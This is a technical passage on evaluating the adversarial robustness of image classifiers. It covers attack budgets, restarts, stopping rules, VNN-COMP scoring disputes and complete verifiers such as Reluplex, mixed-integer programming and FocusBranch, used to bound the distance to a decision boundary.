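Randomised smoothing builds this vote into the classifier. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) describes the procedure, which classifies many noisy copies of the input, returns the class that appears much more often than any other, and abstains if there is none. The tester has to decide beforehand whether abstaining counts as a label change. Brau and colleagues point out that the guarantee from smoothing covers the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. An adversarial example for the inner network is therefore valid for the smoothed classifier only if it also changes the outcome of the vote.

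Szász and colleagues use a stricter definition for environments with unpredictable rounding, which requires every output with nonzero probability to be safe. This makes sense when the variation is tiny, but with deliberate noise nearly any label may occur occasionally, so the same rule could put almost every input at distance zero.

### When the new label is right

A label change is an error only if the new label is wrong for the changed input, and a large enough perturbation can change the true class. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey, since no value is more than 0.5 from the middle. Any image that the classifier labels differently from plain grey is therefore at most 0.5 from the decision boundary, however good the classifier is.

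Even a small perturbation can change what an image shows if it is designed to. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports that an L∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, while random noise of that size doesn't change what the image shows. On CIFAR-10, a change of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers. The paper also shows two changes to ImageNet pictures that have the same Euclidean norm, although one is invisible and the other alters what the picture shows. Because the norm can't distinguish these cases, someone has to look at the image to check that the example is valid.

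In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues took counterexamples from a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, and measured how often the network's new label was a reasonable reading of the changed image. For one MNIST network at radius 0.03, a vote among nine other classifiers accepted the new label in 48 of 695 cases. Their own inspection corrected this to 79, or about 11%, although the paper gives 12.86%. For a CIFAR-10 network, inspection raised the number from 12 to 35 of 615, or about 6%. Most of the counterexamples were real errors, but using other networks to check them was a poor substitute for inspecting the images.

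An example whose new label is also acceptable still gives a valid upper bound on d(x). A tester who wants to find only errors can specify the acceptable labels and search for an input that the classifier assigns any other label. When Afzal and colleagues did this with an image of a 7 that might pass for a 1, the verifier found a nearby image that the network classified as an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the opposite failure as a change that alters an input's true class but not the classifier's label. Searching for label changes never finds these inputs, and a large boundary distance may even be a symptom of this failure.

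### Disputes over the last few digits

Rounding errors cause open disagreements between tools at VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. For each problem, a tool tries either to prove that no counterexample exists or to produce one. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers seldom know the right answer beforehand (SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted counterexamples, is an exception), so they reject a tool's proof if another tool produces a valid counterexample.

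Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by less than a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Suppose that no coordinate in the three-class example may exceed 1. A verifier can then prove that every allowed point has label A, because label C requires x2 > 1 and label B requires x1 > 2. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a second tool could still submit (0, 1.0000005), where C's logit is 0.000002 and the label is C. The proof doesn't rule out this point because it covers only points that meet the original constraints.

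A tool's score can depend heavily on the tolerance. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another, so they scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Adding the tolerance raised the tool SobolBox's wrong answers from 55 to 437 and cut its accepted proofs from 1,122 to 740. The final ranking changed much less, with only fifth and sixth place swapping (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*).

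Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a new rule for checking an example. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input in a fixed reference environment, with set software versions on an ordinary processor, and ignore the output the tool calculated.

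| Result of the reference run | Points for the counterexample | Can it overrule a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Output meets the conditions exactly | Full | Yes |
| Output meets them only within 10⁻⁴ | Full | No |

The second row protects a tool whose counterexample is mathematically valid but comes out slightly differently in the reference software, and it protects the other tool's proof from a doubtful counterexample. Only the first row is good enough for an upper bound on the distance, because in the second the reference model's label may not have changed. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software.

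These disputes usually concern tiny distances. Murray looked for inputs that a verified certifier had marked safe in exact arithmetic but whose label changed nearby in floating point. Murray found them at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in single precision, and at up to 0.009 in half precision. A search over 8-bit images found none at the radii normally used for these models.

The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights. Adding a million to every unit of an MNIST network's last hidden layer, then subtracting the effect, made the rounding errors about a million times larger and left accuracy at 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of them the search found an 8-bit image within that radius with a different label. The certificates can be correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but these 24 examples show that they don't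 hold for the program that actually runs.

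## How much effort to spend and what it buys

If a tester keeps the closest witness that has passed these checks, more searching can tighten the bound and cannot loosen it. But searching takes time, so the tester has to decide where to use extra queries and when to stop.

### A bound that stops falling

When the bound levels off, the gap between it and the true distance can still be any size, so levelling off is not by itself a reason to stop. In the three-class example, with logits A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4, a search that heads for B gets close to 2 within a few steps and then hardly improves, because it has nothing closer to find in that direction, although C is only 1 away.

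With random restarts, improvements also become rarer for a reason unrelated to the gap. If a tester repeats an attack with the same settings from independent random starts, each of the first r runs is equally likely to have found the smallest distance. The chance that run r beats all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1/r, and ties can only lower it. This argument comes from *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (de Amorim, 2026), which concerns a clustering algorithm that people also restart from random points. Summing 1/r over the runs gives at most 5.2 expected improvements in 100 runs and 7.5 in 1,000, counting the first run as an improvement. The last 900 runs therefore bring at most 2.3 improvements on average, whether the bound is nearly exact or ten times too large.

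For example, suppose one start in 10,000 leads to a label change at distance 0.1, and all the others end between 1.00 and 1.05. After 100 runs, there is a 99% chance that no run has found the closer label change and the bound has settled near 1.00.

Extra queries can go into more steps per run, more restarts, more target classes or more kinds of attack, which address different causes of failure. The last column below assumes an attack that uses the margin loss, starts at the origin and searches an L∞ ball of radius 1.5.

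| Extra queries | When they help | Effect in the three-class example |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | The run was still making progress when it ended | None; the run stays at (1.5, 0) |
| More restarts | Other starts lead to a closer part of the boundary | One random start in three finds C |
| More target classes | The nearest class isn't the runner-up | The run aimed at C succeeds |
| More kinds of attack | The method or its loss is at fault | Cross-entropy or Square Attack finds C |

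### More steps

The best-known failure from too few steps involves adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to an image and an adversarially perturbed copy of it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced the method and reported 27.9% accuracy under attack on ImageNet with an L∞ radius of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the best earlier method. The attacks aimed at particular wrong classes and took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. A run that starts from the original image needs at least eight of these steps to reach the edge of the ball, which leaves few steps for changing direction.

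Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. When they ran their own PGD for up to 1,000 steps or until it converged, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. A normally trained network did about as badly at this radius. Logit pairing made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack took longer, but it did not remove the adversarial examples.

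Kannan and colleagues told them that the original figures came from unreleased models, so the 0.6% applies only to the released ones. Later tests found some benefit in certain settings. On CIFAR-10, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, added adversarial logit pairing to a network trained on half clean and half adversarial images. Accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 7.3% to 10.5%. When all the training images were adversarial, accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 6.4%.

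Too few steps can still mislead testers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked 42 pretrained image networks with 10 and then 200 PGD steps, at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. ViT-B/16 withstood the attack on 60.1% of its correctly classified images at 10 steps, but on only 8.4% at 200. For DINO ViT-S/16, the share fell by only 2.0 percentage points. The share of images that survived 10 steps did not predict how much a network would lose by 200, with a rank correlation of −0.006 between the two.

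Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign, which they call drift, in the same short runs. They record how far the margin falls after one gradient step and after the ten-step attack, then divide the difference by the fall a linear model would predict. If the linear model predicts a fall of 4, and the margin falls by 3 after one step and by 5 after ten, the drift is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5. Across networks, median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with later loss.

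The long attack took 41 GPU-hours, compared with about 2 for the short one. Seventeen of the 42 networks lost at least 20 points. If a tester could run the long attack on only 11 networks, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17, while ranking by survival at 10 steps would find 5.

Drift can't show whether the search has missed a class. In the three-class example the logits are linear, so a single step lowers the margin over B by the full predicted amount. The drift is therefore zero, even though the search misses C.

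Even 200 steps were not always enough. Huang and colleagues continued to 500 steps on five of the networks and looked separately at images where the first step had fallen well short of the linear prediction but later steps had made up the difference. Of the images in this group that had survived 200 steps, 27.9% were broken by 500. But four networks trained to be robust did no worse at 200 steps than at 10. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the model, and a tester can look for it by doubling the steps on a sample of inputs until the results stop changing.

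### More restarts

If each independent restart succeeds with probability p, then n restarts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs

n = ⌈ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)⌉.

The three-class example allows an exact value of p. An attack with the margin loss finds C if C's logit is above B's at the start, because the gradient then points along x2. This happens where x2 > (x1 + 2)/4. If the start is uniform in the square where both coordinates lie between −r and r, this region has area 2r² − r, out of a total of 4r². For radii just above 1 and up to 2, therefore,

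p = (r − 0.5)/(2r).

| Radius | p | Restarts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 7 |

Ten restarts always fail at radius 0.9, where there is no adversarial example. All ten also fail about 4% of the time at radius 1.1, where there are some, so a tester who sees ten failures can't be sure that no adversarial example exists.

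The calculation also works in reverse. After n failures, the 95% upper limit on p is the value for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, this is about 3/n when n is large, so a hundred failures give a limit of about 3%. The approximation is too high for small n, where the exact formula gives 26% after ten failures and 45% after five.

This limit applies to the chance p that one more run of the same attack, with the same settings, will succeed. It doesn't limit the number of adversarial examples or the chance that one exists. For example, the margin attack at radius 1.5 fails every time if every run starts at the origin. After 1,000 failures the limit on p is 0.3%, which is correct because p is zero, even though a sixth of the square has label C.

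In high dimensions, p can be extremely small. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) puts the expected number of starts at roughly 1/μ, where μ is the share of starts that lead to the global minimum. If a start has to fall within a particular 90% of the range of every coordinate, μ is 81% with two coordinates but about 10⁻¹⁴¹ with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Attacks on real networks usually need far fewer starts than this suggests, because many starts lead to some label change.

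Mosbach and colleagues found models on which restarts made a large difference. The table below gives the models' accuracy under PGD on 1,000 MNIST digits at an L∞ radius of 0.3. Two of the models were trained with methods that are related to adversarial logit pairing but need less computation. Logit squeezing penalises large logits, and clean logit pairing makes the logits of randomly paired training images more alike.

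| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 larger steps, 1 start | 200 larger steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The second column changes both the number and the size of the steps, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The last column adds only restarts, which found adversarial examples for another 34% of the digits on the model trained with logit squeezing. For some digits, only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a label change. If one start in 1,000 succeeds on an input, the chance that every start fails is 90% with 100 restarts, but less than 0.01% with 10,000. Running 10,000 restarts requires two million gradients per image, which is feasible for a small digit classifier but rarely for a large network.

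### More target classes

When the search moves toward the wrong class, one run aimed at the right class can replace many restarts. In the three-class example at radius 1.5, a single run aimed at C is as effective as eight random starts, if the tester thinks of aiming at C.

With many classes, testers have to choose which ones to target. Aiming 100 PGD iterations at each of the 999 wrong classes of ImageNet takes 199,800 queries per image, while targeting nine classes takes 1,800. Testers commonly choose the classes with the largest logits at the original input, but that order puts C last in the example. Ranking classes by their logit gap divided by the length of its gradient, as DeepFool does, puts C first. This ranking takes extra backward passes, so on ImageNet a tester might apply it only to a shortlist.

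Aiming for a random target class can make an attack succeed less often than using no target. In *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), Square Attack succeeded on 81% of images without a target and 53% with a random one. SimBA, another attack that uses only scores, dropped from 43% to 14%. Choosing the target from the model's ranking of classes on the original image raised Square Attack's success rate to 96%. Running the attack for five iterations before choosing the target raised it to 99%, because the first changes sometimes revealed a better target.

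### More kinds of attack

Repeating one attack can't correct a weakness that all its runs share, so a tester also needs to know how much other attacks would tighten the bound. AttackBench (Cinà and colleagues) measures this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models. A wrapper around each model counts forward and backward passes. After 2,000, it returns only the correct label and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but makes no further progress.

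For each input, AttackBench then takes the smallest distance that any attack found and compares every attack with these minima. Its optimality score uses the curve of robust accuracy against radius. A strong attack makes this curve fall early, which leaves a large area above it and below the model's accuracy on unchanged inputs. The score is that area for one attack divided by the same area for the minima, up to the radius R at which the minima bring robust accuracy to zero. For a finite set of inputs, this comes to

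score = Σ max(R − dₐ(x), 0) / Σ (R − d*(x)),

where dₐ(x) is the distance that attack a found, d*(x) is the smallest distance any attack found, and R is the largest of these d*(x). The sums run over the inputs that the model classifies correctly. A failed attack adds nothing to the upper sum. Averaging the score over models gives an attack's overall score.

A score of 100% means that no other attack in the pool did better, but the whole pool may still be far from d(x). In the three-class example, the origin is at distance 1 from the boundary and the point (−1, −2) is at distance 3. Suppose every attack in the pool follows the margin from the original input. They all find distances of 2 and 3, so R = 3 and each attack scores (1 + 0)/(1 + 0), or 100%. If somebody then adds a run aimed at C, the smallest distance found for the origin drops to 1 and the denominator rises to 2. The old attacks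 now score 50%, although their results haven't changed.

No attack reached 100% overall, so each missed smaller perturbations that another attack found. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% for L0, 93.2% for L1, 92.9% for L2 and 97.6% for L∞. An attack with a high score may still add little to a pool. For example, DDN was one of the two best attacks for L2, but it got no queries in the division by Scionis and colleagues.

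### Dividing a fixed number of queries

Scionis and colleagues studied this question by attacking 1,000 inputs for each of 30 models and each norm. They gave every attack an ordinary run and gave most attacks five random restarts as well. They also aimed runs at the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run had up to 1,000 queries, and they recorded its best distance every 10 queries. They could then calculate from these records, without attacking the models again, what any division of the queries would have achieved.

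They built the division greedily, using 17 of the models:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. Consider raising the allowance of one run to any larger multiple of 100, up to 1,000.
3. Divide the gain in the mean optimality score by the number of added queries.
4. Make the change with the largest quotient, and repeat until the total is used up or nothing improves the score.

If 400 queries for one attack would add 2 points and 100 queries for another would add 1, the procedure chooses the second because it gains twice as much per query. To keep the choices realistic, the procedure allows an attack restarts only if its ordinary run has some queries, and it never gives a run aimed at a less likely class more queries than a run aimed at a more likely one. The procedure is a heuristic and may miss the best division of queries.

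Scionis and colleagues then tested the divisions on the other 13 models. These are the mean scores, where 100 would match the full pool:

| Norm | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| L1 | 97.83 | 98.61 | 98.94 |
| L2 | 98.83 | 99.36 | 99.56 |
| L∞ | 99.29 | 99.47 | 99.57 |

The second extra 4,000 queries gained about half as much as the first extra 4,000. Scores on the 13 new models were within 0.4 points of scores on the 17 used to build the divisions, so the choices were not specific to those 17. But the scores are relative to this pool of attacks, so an average of 99.57 doesn't mean that the bounds are within half a percent of the true distances. The pool contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't properly test defences that hide their gradients.

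Small changes in the score can matter at a particular radius. For one CIFAR-10 model at an L1 radius of 12, increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 lowered the measured robust accuracy from 7.0% to 4.4%. For another, at an L∞ radius of 8/255, the same increase left it at 67.9%.

Adding up the runs by type shows where the queries went:

| Norm | Total | Ordinary runs | Restarts | Runs aimed at a class |
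|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0 |
| L0 | 12,000 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| L1 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| L1 | 12,000 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| L2 | 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0 |
| L2 | 12,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| L∞ | 4,000 | 2,200 | 1,800 | 0 |
| L∞ | 12,000 | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

With 4,000 queries, the procedure made ordinary runs of several attacks and some restarts. It used at most 1,000 of the next 8,000 queries for ordinary runs. Aimed runs took a large share for L0 and L2 but almost none for L1 and L∞, so no single mix suits every norm.

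This need not conflict with the large effect of extra steps that Huang and colleagues found, because the experiments cover different ranges. Scionis and colleagues allowed up to 500 steps per run and used models built to be robust, while the biggest losses between 10 and 200 steps occurred on networks without such training. Several ordinary runs also reached the limit of 1,000 queries, so we can't tell from the experiment whether longer runs would have helped. It is sensible to make the runs long enough before adding other kinds of attack, then use the remaining effort for restarts and target classes.

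### When to stop

A tester can combine these results into a stopping rule:

1. If a requirement names a radius, stop at the first checked witness within it.
2. Otherwise, find a sufficient number of steps by doubling it on a sample of inputs.
3. Run several kinds of attack on every input, and aim at least one of them at several classes.
4. Choose the smallest improvement that matters and the smallest chance per restart, p₀, that is worth pursuing. Restart from random points until ⌈ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀)⌉ runs in a row have brought no such improvement.

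For p₀ = 10% the last step requires 29 restarts in a row without an improvement, and for p₀ = 1% it requires 299. If each restart has a chance p₀ of improving the bound, this many restarts will all miss the improvement at most 5% of the time. The count starts again after each improvement, so a search with several improvements has several chances to stop too early. The risk also adds up over inputs. If each of 1,000 inputs has an improvement that a restart finds with probability 1%, stopping after 299 failed restarts will miss it on about 50 of them.

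Other rules adapt to the results. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run ends somewhere new by dividing the number of outcomes seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 50 restarts include three such outcomes, the estimate is 3/50, or 6%. Attack distances almost never repeat exactly, so a tester would first have to group the runs, for example by new label and rounded distance. The estimate is unreliable after only a few runs, so de Amorim combined it with the 1/r limit and a third estimate based on how often the best result recurs. On 34 clustering data sets, the combined rule stopped after a median of 32 restarts, with a median gap of 0.002% to the best result seen. At this setting, the 1/r limit caps the search at 40 restarts, and the rule reached that cap on 14 of the data sets. For an attack, 40 restarts would have a 96% chance of missing a label change that only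 one start in 1,000 finds.

An example from materials science shows how such a rule can stop a search too early. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) considers a Bayesian rule that predicts the total number of minima from the number found so far, and stops the search when the two differ by 0.5. In a problem with six minima, a random search would stop after 92 runs if it had found all six. By the same formula, it would stop after 67 runs if it had found only five. About a third of the random searches would have stopped before finding all six.

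Comparing two models can sometimes take fewer queries. Scionis and colleagues suggest attacking a new model with 4,000 queries first. If its robust-accuracy curve already lies below an established model's 12,000-query curve, they reject the new model, because further search can only lower its curve. This saves two thirds of the queries, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also only an upper bound that a better attack might lower.

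None of these rules can detect a label change that the chosen attacks never reach. Measuring the remaining gap requires exact distances for at least some inputs. Marro and Lombardi used such distances to compare attack settings.

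## Measuring how loose the bound is

An attack gives an upper bound U on the boundary distance d(x), but it can't tell how far U lies above the true value. To measure that gap, a tester also needs a certified lower bound L, a radius within which a program has proved that the label never changes. The distance then lies in an interval:

L ≤ d(x) ≤ U.

Finding a closer adversarial example lowers the upper bound U, and proving that there are none within a larger radius raises the lower bound L. If an attack fails or a proof attempt runs out of time, the bounds don't change. The true distance is at least L, so U is too large by at most a factor of U/L. With L = 0.10 and U = 0.12, for example, U is at most 20% too large. Before the first proof, L is zero and U could be too large by any factor.

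### Closing the interval with a verifier

Bisection gives a proven lower bound on the distance if a verifier replaces the attack. The verifier must be complete, meaning that with enough time it always returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists within the tested radius.

In the three-class example, with logits A = 0, B = x1 − 2 and C = 4·x2 − 4, the distance from the origin is 1. Bisection with PGD got stuck at 2 because the attack only ever moved towards B. A complete verifier starting from the same witness, (2.5, 0), might give these answers in the L∞ norm:

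| Radius tested | Answer | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1.25 | Witness (0, 1.2) | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | Proof | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | Proof | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.05 | Witness (0, 1.04) | 0.9 | 1.04 |
| 0.97 | Proof | 0.97 | 1.04 |

After five calls to the verifier, U is at most about 7% too large. The first call already finds C, because a complete verifier has to account for every direction.

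Reluplex, a verifier by Katz and colleagues, represents the network as a set of linear equations plus one rule, y = max(z, 0), for each ReLU. It handles the linear part with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and splits a ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases only when necessary. Any solution it finds is an adversarial example within the radius being tested, and if no case has a solution, the radius contains no adversarial examples.

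Each call can take hours, so it pays to start from a good attack. To narrow an interval to 0.001, bisection needs ten calls if U starts at 1 but only six if it starts at 0.042. Carlini and colleagues also extended Reluplex to the L1 norm by writing absolute values as ReLUs:

|a| = max(2a, 0) − a.

This adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and the L1 searches typically took longer than the L∞ ones.

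### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues turn a network into such a program by giving each undecided ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the unit's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Four constraints then force y to equal max(z, 0):

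- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth constraints give y = z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. When a = 0, the first and third give y = 0, and the second requires z to be at most 0. For example, if z = 2, the solver can't choose a = 0, because y would have to be both at most 0 and at least 2.

If the lower bound l and upper bound u on a unit's pre-activation z have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no integer variable. The simplest way to find the bounds is interval arithmetic, which adds up each input's smallest possible contribution to get l and its largest to get u. For a unit with z = 2·x1 − x2 + 0.5 and an input at the origin, z lies between 0.2 and 0.8 at an L∞ radius of 0.1, so the unit is always on. At a radius of 0.3, z ranges from −0.4 to 1.4, and the solver has to consider both cases.

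Interval arithmetic gets looser with each layer, so Tjeng and colleagues solve a linear program for a tighter range, but only for units that interval arithmetic leaves undecided. They also compute the ranges only for inputs inside the ball. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, the whole procedure took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the ranges for all possible images, it took 58 seconds, not counting the time to find those ranges.

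The solver can minimise ‖x′ − x‖ directly, without bisection. As it runs, it keeps the closest adversarial example found so far and a lower bound on the minimum distance, so a tester who stops it early still has an interval containing that distance.

### Bound propagation and branching

Proofs are much faster if the verifier replaces each undecided ReLU by two straight lines, one above it and one below. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, use

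u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Substituting these lines layer by layer gives a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. Its minimum over the ball is its value at x minus the radius times the dual norm of its coefficients. If that minimum is positive, the label can't change within the ball. On small networks, this method was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex, but the exact distances were two to three times the certified bounds.

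A network with two ReLUs shows where the looseness comes from. Let the margin be

m = 1 − max(x1 + x2, 0) − max(x1 − x2, 0)

and start at the origin. Within an L∞ radius r, the two ReLUs add up to at most 2r, so the true distance is 0.5. At r = 0.4, both ReLU inputs range from −0.8 to 0.8, and the upper line for each is half of (z + 0.8). Together, the two lines give m ≥ 0.2 − x1, which can be as low as −0.2. The calculation proves nothing, although no label change exists within 0.4. It treats the ReLUs separately and allows both to be near their upper lines at once, which no real input achieves.

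Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting undecided units into cases and computing the bound again in each:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Lower bound on m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | Undecided | −0.2 | Split the first |
| Off | Undecided | 0.2 | Proved |
| On | Undecided | −0.2 | Split the second |
| On | Off | 0.2 | Proved |
| On | On | 0.2 | Proved |

The method proves only radii below 1/3 without splitting, but it proves every radius below 1/2 with splitting. The number of cases can double with each ReLU, but a good bound settles many of them early, as in the second row.

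This combination leads the field in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of that year's verification competition, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on a GPU and splits ReLUs where the bounds are too weak. It also adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can pass its tightened ranges to a mixed-integer solver.

### Exact distances in changed pixels

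If distance is the number of changed pixels, the lower and upper bounds can be equal. Suppose a verifier proves that changing at most k pixels never alters the label, and an attack finds an adversarial example with k + 1 changed pixels. The distance is then exactly k + 1, provided the verifier works correctly.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples of such pairs. The verifier proved images safe for k changed pixels, a mixed-integer solver found adversarial examples with k + 1 changed pixels, and a forward pass confirmed their new labels.

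An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check individually, so FocusBranch has to rule out many sets at once. Suppose a linear lower bound on the margin equals 1 at the original image, and the five most influential pixels can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.04. Any three pixels together lower it by at most 0.95, so changing three pixels cannot change the predicted class. Four could lower it by 1.05, so this bound cannot rule out a change of class with four pixels.

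FocusBranch then splits the sets of four into groups, for example by requiring a particular pixel to be among those changed. A set that includes any pixel outside the top four lowers the bound by at most 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.99, so all such sets are safe. Out of almost 16 billion sets, only the set of the top four pixels remains, which the mixed-integer solver can check exactly. In the experiments, 92.6% of the successful proofs did not need the solver.

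Running an attack first makes sense. Deng and colleagues used sigma-zero on the greyscale images and skipped any proof that a known adversarial example already ruled out. If the attack has found the true minimum, say five pixels, a single proof that no adversarial example exists within four pixels establishes the distance.

The same argument works in L∞ for stored 8-bit images, because the distance between any two of them is a multiple of 1/255. If a verifier proves that no image within 3/255 of the original has a different label, and a stored image at 4/255 does, then the distance to the nearest stored image with a different label is exactly 4/255.

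### What size of network verifiers can handle

Deng and colleagues gave FocusBranch 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network, on a server with four H100 graphics processors. The table shows how many images FocusBranch proved safe, out of those with no known witness within the given number of pixels. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Network | Neurons | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
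|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 384 | 89 of 89 | 85 of 85 | 70 of 73 | 49 of 61 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 91 of 91 | 81 of 82 | 47 of 68 | 13 of 59 |
| The same, retrained against pixel changes | 1,000 | 89 of 89 | 80 of 80 | 61 of 70 | 29 of 60 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 87 of 87 | 81 of 81 | 69 of 73 | 49 of 64 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 of 68 | 54 of 60 | 32 of 54 | 4 of 47 |
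| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 8 of 9 | – | – | – |

The number of neurons in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. At six pixels, FocusBranch did much better on a network with 3,604 neurons than on one with 1,000, and retraining the smaller network more than doubled the number of cases proved. Difficulty also depends on the method, and a mixed-integer solver on its own proved none of the convolutional cases.

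For L∞, Tjeng and colleagues had verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs by 2019. The 2026 competition went further, with problems based on vision transformers and on VGG-16, an ImageNet network with about 138 million weights. But a solver only has to decide whether a given property holds, and in a set of 100 problems it may have just 3.6 minutes for each. Each answer moves one end of the interval, while finding an exact distance requires proofs right up to the boundary, where they are hardest. Exact distances are therefore realistic for networks with a few thousand neurons, and for larger ones if training or a small radius keeps most units always on or always off.

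### One attack against exact distances

Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure how close the Carlini–Wagner attack came to the true minimum. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights, fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. For each of ten images, they targeted the nine other digits, which made 90 searches per norm. They repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network. The table covers only the searches that finished.

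| Network | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The average for L∞ was about 12%, but individual cases varied widely. In many cases, the exact distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's, so the attack's bound was 1.4 to 1.7 times the exact distance.

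The finished searches are also not a random sample. The attack's mean distance over all 90 L∞ searches on the ordinary network was 0.063, so the 52 unfinished ones must have averaged about 0.078, almost twice as much as the finished ones. Reluplex evidently finished more often when the boundary was close. The 12% is therefore weak evidence about inputs with more distant boundaries, whose exact distances remain unknown.

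The large gaps came from the local minima described earlier, which the attack reached by setting off in the wrong direction. A ReLU that is off at the original input is one possible cause, because it contributes nothing to the gradient there. Suppose the margin is

m = 1 − 0.5·x1 − 4·max(x2 − 0.3, 0).

At the origin, the gradient has no x2 component, so the attack moves along x1 and reaches the boundary at distance 2. Along x2, the ReLU turns on at 0.3 and the margin reaches zero at 0.55. An attack that starts at (0, 0.4) finds the closer boundary at once.

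A random start has a fair chance of turning on the right unit when there are two coordinates, but with 784 coordinates, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 1/28 in any particular direction. This may be why random steps did little to help Carlini and colleagues.

If the attack did badly for one target digit, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. Aiming the same attack at more classes may therefore not help on such an input, and a different kind of attack is a better use of the queries.

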